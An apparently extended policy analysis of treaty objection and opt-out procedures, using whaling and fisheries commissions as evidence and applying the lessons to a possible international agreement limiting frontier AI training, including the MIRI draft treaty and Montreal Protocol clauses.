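| They object | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| They veto the measure under consensus | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| They leave the treaty | 70 | 15 | 15 |

Critics can compare the second row with the first and say that objections removed 35 units, while defenders can compare it with the third and say that the procedure preserved 15 units that a veto would have eliminated. The two large states are key states, meaning that a measure achieves little without them. The two sides assume different things about what these states would do if they could not object.

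Leaving the treaty saves as much as objecting, but it may end the two states' duties to report catches and accept inspection. The other eight states would then know less about 70 per cent of the original catch. A state that objects also remains bound by the treaty's other rules and can accept the measure later.

The comparison changes if consensus produces a weak measure instead of none. A 20 per cent cut that all ten states accept saves 20 units, while a 50 per cent cut that exempts the two largest saves 15. Consensus therefore saves more whenever the large states would agree to a cut of more than 15 per cent.

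A majority rule without objections raises a different problem for defenders. If the large states stay and comply, it saves 50 units. If they leave, it still saves 15, the same as if they had objected. With a one-in-five chance that they stay, the average saving is 22 units:

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 22

If only catches matter, then, the threat of exit does not justify an objection procedure. Defenders need a further reason. They could argue that the treaty would never have existed without the procedure, that the other members would lose valuable information if a state left, or that the small states would stop restraining themselves once the large ones had gone.

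Even the saving of 15 units could disappear, because the large states might catch the fish that the small ones spare. Their own catch would then rise by about a fifth, from 70 to 85 units.

### Whale catches since the moratorium

The yearly totals below are sums from the IWC's *Total catches*, which lists whales killed from the 1985/86 season to 2022 by country and type of hunt. They leave out subsistence hunts by indigenous and local communities, illegal catches and unofficial reports, and they count each Antarctic season in the year it began.

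| Year | Commercial | Special permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 | 1,555 |
| 1991 | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| 1998 | 625 | 490 | 1,115 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 999 | 0 | 999 |

WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2010) gives the same total of 6,361 for the 1986/87 season.

Commercial whale catches were 84 per cent lower in 2022 than in 1986. But the moratorium did not bind any of the states that were whaling commercially in 1986. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed all 6,176 whales taken commercially that year, under objections, and the Soviet Union alone took 3,028 of them. By 1988 all three had stopped commercial whaling. Japan was withdrawing its objection, but Norway and the Soviet Union kept theirs, so a legal obligation under the moratorium cannot explain why those two stopped.

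The comparison misses some of the moratorium's direct effect because the IWC's list starts with the season when the zero limits took effect, so it leaves out countries that had already stopped whaling. The year 1986 also isn't typical of earlier whaling, because the IWC had been cutting quotas before the moratorium applied, including a cut of more than 60 per cent in Norway's main minke quota for a single year.

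The same list shows which legal routes the whaling states used.

| Legal route, 1985/86 to 2022 | Whales killed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objection (Japan, Norway, Soviet Union) | 27,702 | 57% |
| Special permit (mainly Japan) | 18,557 | 38% |
| Reservation (Iceland) | 1,454 | 3% |
| Outside the Convention (Japan) | 1,136 | 2% |

Objections made more than half of this whaling lawful, which supports the critics. But Japan killed about 17,600 whales under special permits after it gave up its objection, more than three times as many as it had killed under the objection from 1985/86 onward. Giving up the objection therefore moved part of the hunt to special permits. It also reduced the hunt at first, from 2,769 whales in 1986 to 241 in 1988, but by 2005 the yearly catch had risen to 1,243.

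The campaign group EIA (2024) says the moratorium prevented the extinction of several great whale species and let some populations recover. Catch figures alone cannot confirm this, but the timing of the decline in catches suggests that the vote had effects beyond its legal force. The moratorium gave governments and campaigners a standard for judging countries that kept whaling. Under a consensus rule, Norway or Japan could have stopped the IWC from setting it.

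### What the commission learns from objectors and leavers

Norway reports its catches as an IWC member, and the Scientific Committee reviews the whale counts Norway uses to set its quotas. The IWC still lists Japan's catch by species and area, even though Japan left in 2019. The list for 2022 shows 187 Bryde's whales, 58 minke whales and 25 sei whales.

Japan keeps sending the figures partly because it has reasons to cooperate beyond the Whaling Convention, including its duty under the law of the sea to work through international organisations. Other countries outside the Convention provide less. The IWC's *Total catches since 1986* describes its Indonesian figures as unconfirmed reports from a non-member. For 2019 to 2022, the newer list repeats an average of eighteen sperm whales a year because the IWC had no information.

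When Japan left the IWC, the commission lost more influence over Japan than information about it. If the IWC adopts a new measure, Norway, which is still a member, must object in time or comply, while Japan does not have to do either. The IWC had little inspection of either country to lose, because its members never completed their planned inspection scheme. A country's exit could do more harm to a treaty with working inspections. In the north-west Atlantic, for example, the European Community objected to its halibut quota but stayed in the fisheries organisation, and it later agreed to put independent observers on all its vessels there.

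Leaving also harms a state diplomatically, though perhaps only modestly. Schmidt studied treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from one, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with that state over the next seven years. Withdrawal is not especially rare. Helfer counted 1,546 cases between 1945 and 2004, although they involved only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties in his data.

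Some governments leave as a way to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to press for changes, and later rejoined both. The Soviet Union and its allies had done much the same in the 1950s. Drafters therefore cannot assume that a government will object only when it is unwilling to leave, or that a departure is final.

### Consensus bodies and majority bodies

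Nobody has shown that one decision rule protects fish better than the other. Schatz says there are no in-depth empirical studies of how decision rules affect the performance of fisheries bodies, and he warns against general claims about best practice. The bodies differ in their species, waters and members, and any of these may matter more than the decision rule.

Consensus makes it hard to change whatever rule already exists, so it can protect a strict limit as well as block a new one. Critics usually say it produces weak measures or none, and Schiffman describes the results as the lowest common denominator. The deadlock over southern bluefin tuna partly supports him, but the veto there also kept an old catch limit in place when Japan wanted to raise it.

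A treaty that requires consensus can avoid deadlock by including a default. In the pollock agreement for the central Bering Sea, Russia and the United States wanted a veto so that the states with distant-water fleets could not outvote them. If the parties cannot agree on a harvest level, the agreement's default is to set it using information about the stock from the two coastal states.

Counts of measures also don't settle the question. FAO found that the Antarctic commission, which decides by consensus, went from about twenty conservation measures to about sixty after 1990. The Atlantic tuna commission, which can vote, went from fewer than five regulations to about thirty. These figures show that consensus and voting bodies can both adopt measures, but not how strict the measures were or whether members obeyed them.

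An objection leaves a formal notice, but Schiffman found that consensus bodies often keep no record of proposals that fail. A researcher who counts only recorded cases will therefore underestimate the harm from vetoes compared with the harm from objections.

The Indian Ocean's two attempts to limit fish aggregating devices are easier to compare because they concern the same fishery. They fit the ten-state example because the main fleets objected to the strict 2023 rule, but the weaker 2024 measure covers them. However, the sponsors of the strict rule may have won a better compromise because they had shown they could get the votes.

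Evidence on the remaining option, majority votes with no right to object, is especially scarce. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, found that environmental treaties rarely allow it. When members can amend a treaty by majority, the change usually binds only states that ratify it. When silence counts as acceptance, members usually adopt the change by consensus first. Even under the Montreal Protocol, which lets a two-thirds majority bind all members, they had made every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged them to agree, but Helfer concluded that nobody had tested such powers when states were deeply divided.

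### How much can so few cases prove?

Governments choose decision rules based partly on the disputes they expect. If they include objection procedures mainly where they foresee serious conflict, those treaties may perform badly because of the conflict rather than the procedures. Research on withdrawal clauses suggests that negotiators do fit them to the problem. Koremenos and Allison Nau studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found longer notice periods for withdrawal where states had more reason to cheat while others complied.

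No case shows what would have happened under a different objection clause. The same few whaling states recur across the cases, and the moratorium was a single decision. Stocks, markets and American policy were also changing at the time. The cases can rule out some simple explanations but don't show how much the clause itself contributed.

The seven states that voted against the moratorium make a useful comparison because only four of them objected to it. The catch figures come from the IWC's list.

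| State | Objected in time? | Whales killed in the 1980s, from the 1985/86 season | Later commercial whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | None | None |
| South Korea | No | 69 under special permits | None lawful; 171 whales killed illegally from 2000 to 2022 |
| Iceland | No | 362 under special permits | In some years since 2006, under a reservation |
| Peru | Yes, but withdrew in 1983 | None | None |
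| Soviet Union, later Russia | Yes, and kept it | 6,056 under its objection | None |
| Japan | Yes, but withdrew in 1987–88 | 5,519 under its objection, then 844 under special permits | Since 2019, outside the Convention |
| Norway | Yes, and kept it | 752 under its objection, then 46 under special permits | Since 1993, under its objection |

Objecting to the whaling moratorium in 1982 predicts little about which states hunt whales today. The four objectors and the three states that did not object had all stopped commercial whaling by 1988, whether or not the moratorium bound them. Two of the objectors later resumed, as did one of the others.

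The objection clause seems to have had more effect on which states stayed in the commission. Iceland and Japan left while the moratorium bound them, whereas Norway and Russia, which it did not bind, remained members. This is some of the best evidence for the defenders' view that an opt-out can keep a state inside a treaty. But Brazil, Peru and South Korea also stayed, although the moratorium bound them, so a binding rule may drive out only those states that still badly want to do what it forbids.

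### The clause or the cost?

If wording does not explain why whaling stopped, pressure from other states is a more likely cause. Norway announced its pause soon after the United States threatened sanctions, Japan withdrew its objection to protect its fishing rights, and Peru withdrew its objection in return for a quota. The Soviet Union is the largest case, but we can't safely count it as a success for pressure because the IWC's catch list shows when it stopped whaling but not why.

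Pressure also worked outside whaling. Japan once held reservations to the sea turtle trade ban under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty. According to Schiffman, Japan would not have withdrawn them without a coordinated campaign by environmental groups and other conservation-minded parties.

But the threat has to be believable, and the penalty has to outweigh the value of the activity. A state that threatens to withdraw a benefit must also still have that benefit to offer. The threat of an embargo in 1993 did not end Norway's renewed hunt, and certification in 1988 did not end Japan's research whaling, since Japan no longer had a fishing share to lose.

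Weak demand now also limits whaling. Norway's whalers took about a quarter of their quota in 2026, and Iceland's main whaling company cancelled its 2025 hunt, citing weak prices in Japan. Trade restrictions have kept the market for whale meat small, but neither the moratorium nor foreign pressure directly explains these low catches.

Wording still determines how easily a state can resume commercial whaling. Norway needed only a decision by its own government. Iceland spent a decade outside the Convention and applied three times before rejoining with an exemption, and Japan had to leave the Convention.

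A treaty's text can also place burdens on states that object. The South Pacific fisheries treaty, for example, requires objectors to adopt a substitute rule and defend it before a panel. But such burdens can weaken over time. Under the world trade agreement of 1947, a state could temporarily raise trade barriers to protect an industry from a surge of imports, but was supposed to compensate the countries it harmed or face retaliation. Helfer reports that members used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while compensation and retaliation dwindled until they hardly mattered. Governments came to rely instead on conditions that a state had to meet before using the clause, and other members could challenge its compliance before a dispute settlement body.

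## How far does the comparison with whaling and fisheries hold for AI?

The comparison holds for the bargaining problem. A few states carry out most AI development, any limit would need frequent revision, and a state that opts out could gain an advantage over those that comply. The comparison holds less well for the consequences of opting out. When Norway hunts under its objection, other countries' restraint still saves whales, but one state's unrestricted development might defeat the purpose of a limit on AI. Some other AI rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would keep much of their value even if a key state opted out.

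### What an AI measure might require

The most detailed draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. Their draft contains strict versions of three measures that governments might consider:

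- **A limit on training.** Developers train a model by running calculations on specialised chips, and they count these in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed.
- **Approval and testing.** Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body can test the resulting models. A milder rule would only oblige companies to test a model before releasing it.
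- **Inspection of data centres.** Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A more modest agreement might only require members to tell each other when an AI system causes serious harm.

### Who the key states would be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 per cent is in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18 per cent is elsewhere. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

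By this measure the United States is about as dominant in AI as Chile is in the South Pacific jack mackerel fishery. But computing capacity is a poor guide to who can build the most advanced models. China's share is only 10 per cent, yet Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI has found that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a country with much less of it can stay close by concentrating its chips on a few projects. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its figures for Chinese ownership.

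The number of key states also depends on where the limit is set. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a developer achieves half that speed and trains for three months (7.8 million seconds), the number of chips it needs to reach MIRI's limit is:

10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 260

Many countries could obtain 260 chips. If the limit were a thousand times higher, a developer would need about 260,000, or 1.5 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI (2026) reports worldwide, and few countries could assemble that many. A strict limit therefore needs far wider membership than a loose one, although a small state that trained slightly above the strict limit would still be far behind the leaders.

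### Where the comparison holds

Catch limits change as scientists revise their estimates, and an AI limit would go out of date faster. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* describes how quickly the hardware is growing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, so a fixed limit would allow more and more capable systems. This is partly why their draft restricts research as well as training.

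At that pace, even the deadlines in an objection procedure matter. Objections can delay a whaling amendment for 210 days, and in that time the training that an AI limit allows would become almost twice as effective.

Governments would also argue about the science, as they did over the moratorium. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses, and they would limit computing power only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A government that wanted to object could easily find scientific grounds, and a review panel would struggle to judge them.

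An objector also stands to gain in both settings. In a fishery it can catch the fish that others leave, and in AI it can keep developing while others pause. If the United States froze its development while China objected, a seven-month US lead could disappear within a year. Investment and researchers might also move to the exempt country. Finke describes today's developers as competitors who want, or claim to want, to slow down but fear being overtaken.

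### How much can one state undo?

Norway's whale hunt is too small to cancel the benefit of other countries' restraint. The 1995 halibut dispute is a closer parallel to AI, because the European Community's claim could have pushed the catch far over the limit. But a depleted fish stock can often recover, so governments have a chance to correct a mistake.

Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, restraint by some states would not give partial protection the way it did in the earlier example of ten states sharing a fishery. Nine states could comply fully, and the tenth could still cause the catastrophe that the limit was meant to prevent.

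This is a claim about one kind of danger, and even there partial compliance may be worth something. Suppose that two states each run a project with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

If one state stops and the other objects, the risk falls from 19 to 10 per cent. The benefit is smaller if both projects would fail for the same reason or if the objector uses its freedom to take more risks, and larger if the objector slows down because it no longer fears a rival. Nobody knows which of these effects would be strongest.

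Partial compliance might also gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An objection from either leading country would therefore shorten the delay much more than one from any other country.

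### Would rivals match each other's objections?

Objections spread from member to member in the Indian Ocean, where the main stakes were commercial. The United States and China are also military rivals, so if one opted out of a measure in an AI agreement, the other might do the same, even if it would have preferred that both comply. Those two opt-outs alone would exempt the countries that have received about 82 per cent of recent AI computing power.

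Withdrawal carries the same danger. Scher and colleagues warn that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Finke explains that under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, one party's notice of termination would end the treaty for all parties within two years. Japan eventually gave that notice, though Finke still counts the treaty as a relative success.

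Rivalry could also discourage objections. In a fisheries commission with thirty members, an objector can hope that most of the others will stay bound. Under an AI agreement, a government that expects its only serious rival to respond at once has less to gain from being exempt. This deters the government only if it prefers mutual restraint to a race, and it may prefer the race if it expects to win.

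### Private companies and the chip supply

Whaling, like AI, is a private business, but a tiny one. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A treaty would apply to these companies only through national law, so a government could accept a measure and then enforce it weakly instead of objecting to it.

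An AI company might also rent computing power in a country that had objected and move its work there, much as European owners have tuna vessels under the flags of Indian Ocean countries. Members would have to decide whether a limit applies to the company, the chips or both.

A state that objects to an AI agreement is in one respect more exposed to pressure than a whaling state, which needs little more than boats and buyers. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so other states might be able to cut off the objector's supply. China could not easily replace those chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to threaten, just as it had less of Japan's fishing share left to threaten in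 1988. It is also unclear who could credibly threaten the United States.

### Hidden breaches

Chips are harder to track than whale carcasses, which inspectors can count at a landing station, because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

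Large data centres are much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At half speed, these could complete a training run at MIRI's limit in about seven hours. Satellite images can't show whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to the chips. Restrictions on research would be the hardest to check, since a project on a new method might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

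Objections are less informative when states can cheat in secret. A state that objects announces that it will not comply, which lets the other members respond, but a state that expects to cheat unnoticed has no reason to object. A treaty that banned objections might therefore turn some open refusals into hidden ones, and a low number of objections would be weak evidence that an AI measure was working.

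### Rules that do not need every state

These problems are most serious for a limit on training. The table gives a rough assessment of what each measure would still achieve if a key state opted out.

| Measure | What would remain |
|---|---|
| Limit on training | Some delay and fewer risky projects, but perhaps no lasting protection |
| Testing before release | Protection for users in complying states, if the rule also covers foreign models |
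| Inspection of data centres | Assurance about the members that accept inspection, but none about the objector |
| Incident reporting | Warnings from all the other members |

Incident reporting suffers least from opt-outs because a warning from one country helps all the others, even those that don't report. Some of this work does not need a treaty. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a research database with 370 incidents recorded in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

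A reporting scheme without the United States would still have a large gap, because members might learn of a failure at an American developer only after the product had reached them. Reports also become less reliable when much depends on them. Finke considers making a low number of incidents a condition for relaxing a limit on AI, but warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately.

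A requirement to test models before release can affect companies in an objecting state, because they have to comply to sell in a member's market. It does little about models that a company or an army uses only internally.

### What existing and draft texts provide

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets general duties but no numerical limits. The table compares it with MIRI's draft and with Finke's recommendations for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training.

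| | Council of Europe | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Every party must accept | Consensus of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China | No general rule; parties must agree on conditions for relaxing the cap |
| Objection procedure | None | None for amendments; Council members have a veto | None |
| Reservations | Only one, for federal states | Articles on revision and withdrawal are silent | Recommendations are silent |
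| Withdrawal | At any time, with about three months' notice | For "extraordinary events", with 12 months' notice | For extraordinary events, with four months' notice |
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

Every party to the Council of Europe convention must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so the convention does not need an objection procedure, but any party can block an update. Article 34 allows federal states to limit their obligations to fit their constitutions, and then provides that "No other reservation may be made". The text does not address whether a state that leaves may return, but a returning state could not add a new exemption the way Iceland did when it rejoined the IWC.

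The convention's scope makes opting out less necessary. Article 3 excludes national defence, so a government could train a military model of any size without filing an objection. The article also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and it does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and "taking other appropriate measures", and can change its choice at any time.

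The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members, so it can operate without either of the leading AI states. The Whaling Convention could not enter into force until five named governments had ratified it.

MIRI's draft gives the most control to the two key states, the United States and China. Whaling states that lost a vote could object, but these two can each block an amendment, because amendments take effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council". Amendments bind all other members, which have no vote and no right to object. If those members oppose an amendment, they can only recommend changes or withdraw. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A veto could therefore stop a tighter limit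 from lasting, but it also protects the strict starting limit from being loosened.

The silence on reservations could matter because, if no other article forbids them, the general rule that applied to Iceland would allow any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The omission may be unintentional. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a warning that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

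Under the MIRI draft, a state may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the condition restrains it little. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause. The main barrier in the draft is that a departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable during the one-year notice period. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it would still face "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions on leaving go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. These conditions might hold back a small state, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China surrendering its chips to comply with a treaty it was abandoning.

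Finke is concerned instead about a country outside the agreement starting to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so he proposes four months' notice to let members leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's longer notice period protects the remaining members from the one that leaves. If every state capable of frontier development had joined, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

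His five-year term creates another way out. If the parties cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the cap before the term ends, they need a new agreement to extend the cap. A key state could then end it for everyone by refusing.

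## Which treaty clauses could limit opt-outs by the leading AI states?

Treaty clauses can delay opt-outs, penalize them and make them harder to justify, but they cannot hold the United States or China to a limit that its government is determined to escape. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has some of the strictest clauses in use. Its members can tighten limits for everyone by vote, and a state that leaves loses its trade in the chemicals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give notice before leaving, but this did not stop North Korea from leaving. Members of an AI agreement could threaten to withhold chips from objectors, but the threat would work less well against the United States than against most other states, because US companies design most of the chips.

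### Core duties closed to objection

A treaty can list certain duties, forbid reservations to them and allow objections only to other measures. In an AI agreement, the protected duties might include reporting serious incidents, declaring large data centres, admitting inspectors and observing a ceiling on training.

The Whaling Convention let governments object even to the moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected but still reports its catches, and the European Community accepted observers on its ships after the halibut dispute. Governments seem to tolerate reporting and observers even when they reject a limit, so they would give up little if an AI agreement barred objections to these duties.

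Barring opt-outs from the limit itself would require much more of governments. They would have to accept in advance whatever ceiling the others might later set on a technology whose value nobody can predict. The United States also has a constitutional problem. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision on exemptions for a pesticide that the Montreal Protocol's members had made after ratification. The court doubted that Congress could give lawmaking power to an international body in this way. Such a ruling does not release the country from its obligations to other states, but American companies could ignore a new limit until Congress or a regulator put it into domestic law.

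### How the Montreal Protocol binds every member

The Montreal Protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, and no party can object to it. Article 2(9)(d), quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes adjustments binding on all parties, normally six months after they receive formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

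The Montreal Protocol's 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. But adjustments take months to apply. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives 22 September 1993 as the date when the adjustments of November 1992 took effect. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an official notice to members, most of those adopted on 7 December 1995 applied from 5 August 1996. An AI limit would need to take effect faster.

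The original voting rule also protected the largest users. A contested adjustment needed two thirds of the votes and the support of members that accounted for at least half of total consumption. An amendment later replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing and other countries. If an AI agreement used the 1987 rule with computing power in place of consumption, the United States would have a veto, because it has well over half of the computing power, while China could be outvoted.

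The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the listed chemicals with states that stay out, leave or decline an amendment. Under Article 4 of the consolidated text, published as *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), members may not buy these chemicals from a non-party or sell them to it, unless they find that it is observing the limits anyway. A member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. A state that has been bound for four years can leave on a year's notice, but the trade rules then apply to it as a non-party.

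This is the best precedent for a strict AI clause, but the ozone problem was easier to solve. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, often at a profit, whereas a country that gives up more advanced AI has no similar substitute. Because members have made adjustments by consensus, nobody knows whether a large outvoted state would comply. The division between adjustments and amendments is still worth copying. Members of an AI agreement could lower an existing training limit by vote but would need fresh ratification to regulate a new kind of activity.

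### Limited grounds, an equivalent measure and fast review

An AI agreement could limit opt-outs by following the South Pacific fisheries treaty, which lets a state object only on permitted grounds and requires it to adopt an equivalent measure. A panel reviews both the grounds and the measure. No panel has reviewed an objection from the state that catches most of the fish.

Whether a substitute can be equivalent depends on the AI measure it replaces. A state that refuses foreign inspectors might offer devices on its chips that report what the chips are computing, and experts could test how much those devices reveal. A substitute for a training limit is harder to judge. A state might reject a limit on computing power and offer to ban models with dangerous abilities instead. Finke thinks such bans may be possible, but says nobody has defined the ability levels in a way that would withstand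 developers trying to get round them. Without such a definition, a panel could not tell whether the two rules had the same effect.

Review would also have to be faster than in the South Pacific, where it has taken up to 82 days. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, as one estimate has it, the effectiveness of a fixed training budget grows over 82 days by a factor of:

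3^(82/365) ≈ 1.28

That is a gain of 28 per cent. Scher and colleagues allow 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint about compliance and five days to answer it. A panel could hardly judge an objection in five days, but a standing panel with its own technical staff might do so in thirty. The measure could also bind the objector until the panel rules. Otherwise a government with a hopeless case could object just to gain time for one more training run.

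The leading states would probably dislike the hearing more than the deadline. Their strongest reasons for rejecting a limit might concern military projects, which neither would want to describe to a panel that includes a rival's nominee.

### Objections that expire unless renewed

Objections under the High Seas Treaty last three years and can be renewed, but three years is too long for AI. At the rate used above, the computing needed for a given ability would fall to one twenty-seventh in that time, and the reasons for the objection might by then have little to do with the technology. A term of six months or a year would fit better.

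A clause that makes objections expire unless they are renewed works best against the objections that matter least. Russia, which does no commercial whaling, might have let its objection to the moratorium lapse, but Norway would have renewed its objection every time.

An expiry clause could still help after a change of government. A new American president who disagreed with a predecessor's objection could let it lapse without announcing a concession to China. Key states have little reason to refuse the clause, since they would only have to renew the objections they wanted to keep.

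### The earlier rule as a fallback

When a state objects to a new limit, the treaty can keep the old one in force for that state. This worked badly for Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna because the older plan that still binds India does not limit its catch. In whaling, Norway had no older limit to fall back on, because the IWC had set its earlier catch limits season by season and they had run out.

An AI agreement would need a first limit strict enough to be worth keeping, with no end date. Under Finke's proposed five-year term, an objector would be bound by no limit if the agreement expired. Even a permanent limit would become less effective as training methods improved, so drafters could make it fall by a fixed percentage each year unless members vote to stop the reduction. A state that objected to a faster cut would still be bound by the scheduled one.

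A key state that foresees this will bargain harder over the first limit, because it may be bound by it for years. The clause moves much of the dispute to the original negotiation, where the state can still refuse to sign.

### Loss of benefits while an objection stands

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A treaty could apply the same export restriction to objectors and extend it to rented computing power and trained models.

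Pressure on objecting states has had mixed results. American threats over fishing rights helped make Japan withdraw its whaling objection, but the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's restrictions on chartering ships to objectors did not stop India, Oman and Somalia from objecting in 2026.

A penalty in the treaty itself would be harder to challenge as unlawful than American sanctions over whaling, because the objecting state would have accepted it when it joined. The penalty could also be automatic, so that a friendly government could not waive it. But an automatic penalty would rule out bargains like the 1984 deal between the United States and Japan.

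China already cannot buy the best American chips, so a threat to cut off its supply would have little effect unless the agreement first allowed sales. The United States would then have to sell its main rival chips it has withheld for years, presumably under inspection. American leaders might refuse the clause for that reason, even though it would place little burden on their own country.

Any such penalty should leave warnings about accidents in place. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026. Closing the channel to an objector would leave both countries less informed while one of them was not bound by the limit.

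### A measure that needs every key state

A treaty can also keep a measure from taking effect until every key state accepts it. The Montreal Protocol applied a version of this rule to its own entry into force, which required at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. An AI treaty might define a key state as one with more than a certain share of regulated computing power. The choice of threshold would be contentious, since a figure of 15 per cent, for example, would mean that China's acceptance was not required.

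With a veto, no state would have to restrain itself while its main rival went ahead. The drawback is deadlock, as in the southern bluefin tuna commission, where the veto blocked a higher catch limit. In AI, it would more often block a stricter limit, because the technology keeps advancing.

Key states would welcome this clause, since it protects each of them from the others. Countries that bear the risks of AI without building much of it would resist it. One concession to them would be a deadline after which silence counts as acceptance, as it does under the Whaling Convention. The United States or China could still block a measure, but only by objecting openly.

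### One objection under four designs

Suppose three states hold all the computing power that an agreement regulates. State A has 60 per cent, B has 25 and C has 15. An earlier limit already binds all three. The members adopt a stricter one, and A objects. The table shows how much computing power the stricter limit would cover.

| Design | After A objects | If B follows | What could change A's position? |
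|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling clause | 40% | 15% | Its own decision |
| Reasoned review | 40%, with A under a substitute rule | 15%, with A and B under substitutes | A panel ruling |
| Loss of benefits | 40% | 15% | The cost of losing chips or markets |
| Joint acceptance | 0% | 0% | A compromise that all three accept |

Under the whaling clause, if state A objects to a rule, state B gets extra time to respond. If the two are rivals, B will probably use that time to object too, and state C then has little reason to accept the rule alone.

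Reasoned review gives B less reason to follow A in opting out, because A must restrain itself in some other way from the start. If the panel rejects both A's reasons and its substitute measure, the stricter limit binds A, and coverage returns to 100 per cent in law. If A defied the ruling, coverage would stay at 40 per cent in practice, but A would be breaking the treaty instead of using a right under it, and the others would have a much stronger legal case for retaliating.

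The effect of withholding benefits depends on who makes the chips. Assume that a state with a normal supply doubles its computing power in a year, and that A buys its chips from C. If C stops selling to A, then after a year A still has 60 units, B has 50 and C has 30. The stricter limit covers:

(50 + 30) ÷ (60 + 50 + 30) ≈ 57%

Now assume that A makes the chips and retaliates by cutting off the other two. A grows to 120 units while B and C stay at 25 and 15:

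(25 + 15) ÷ (120 + 25 + 15) = 25%

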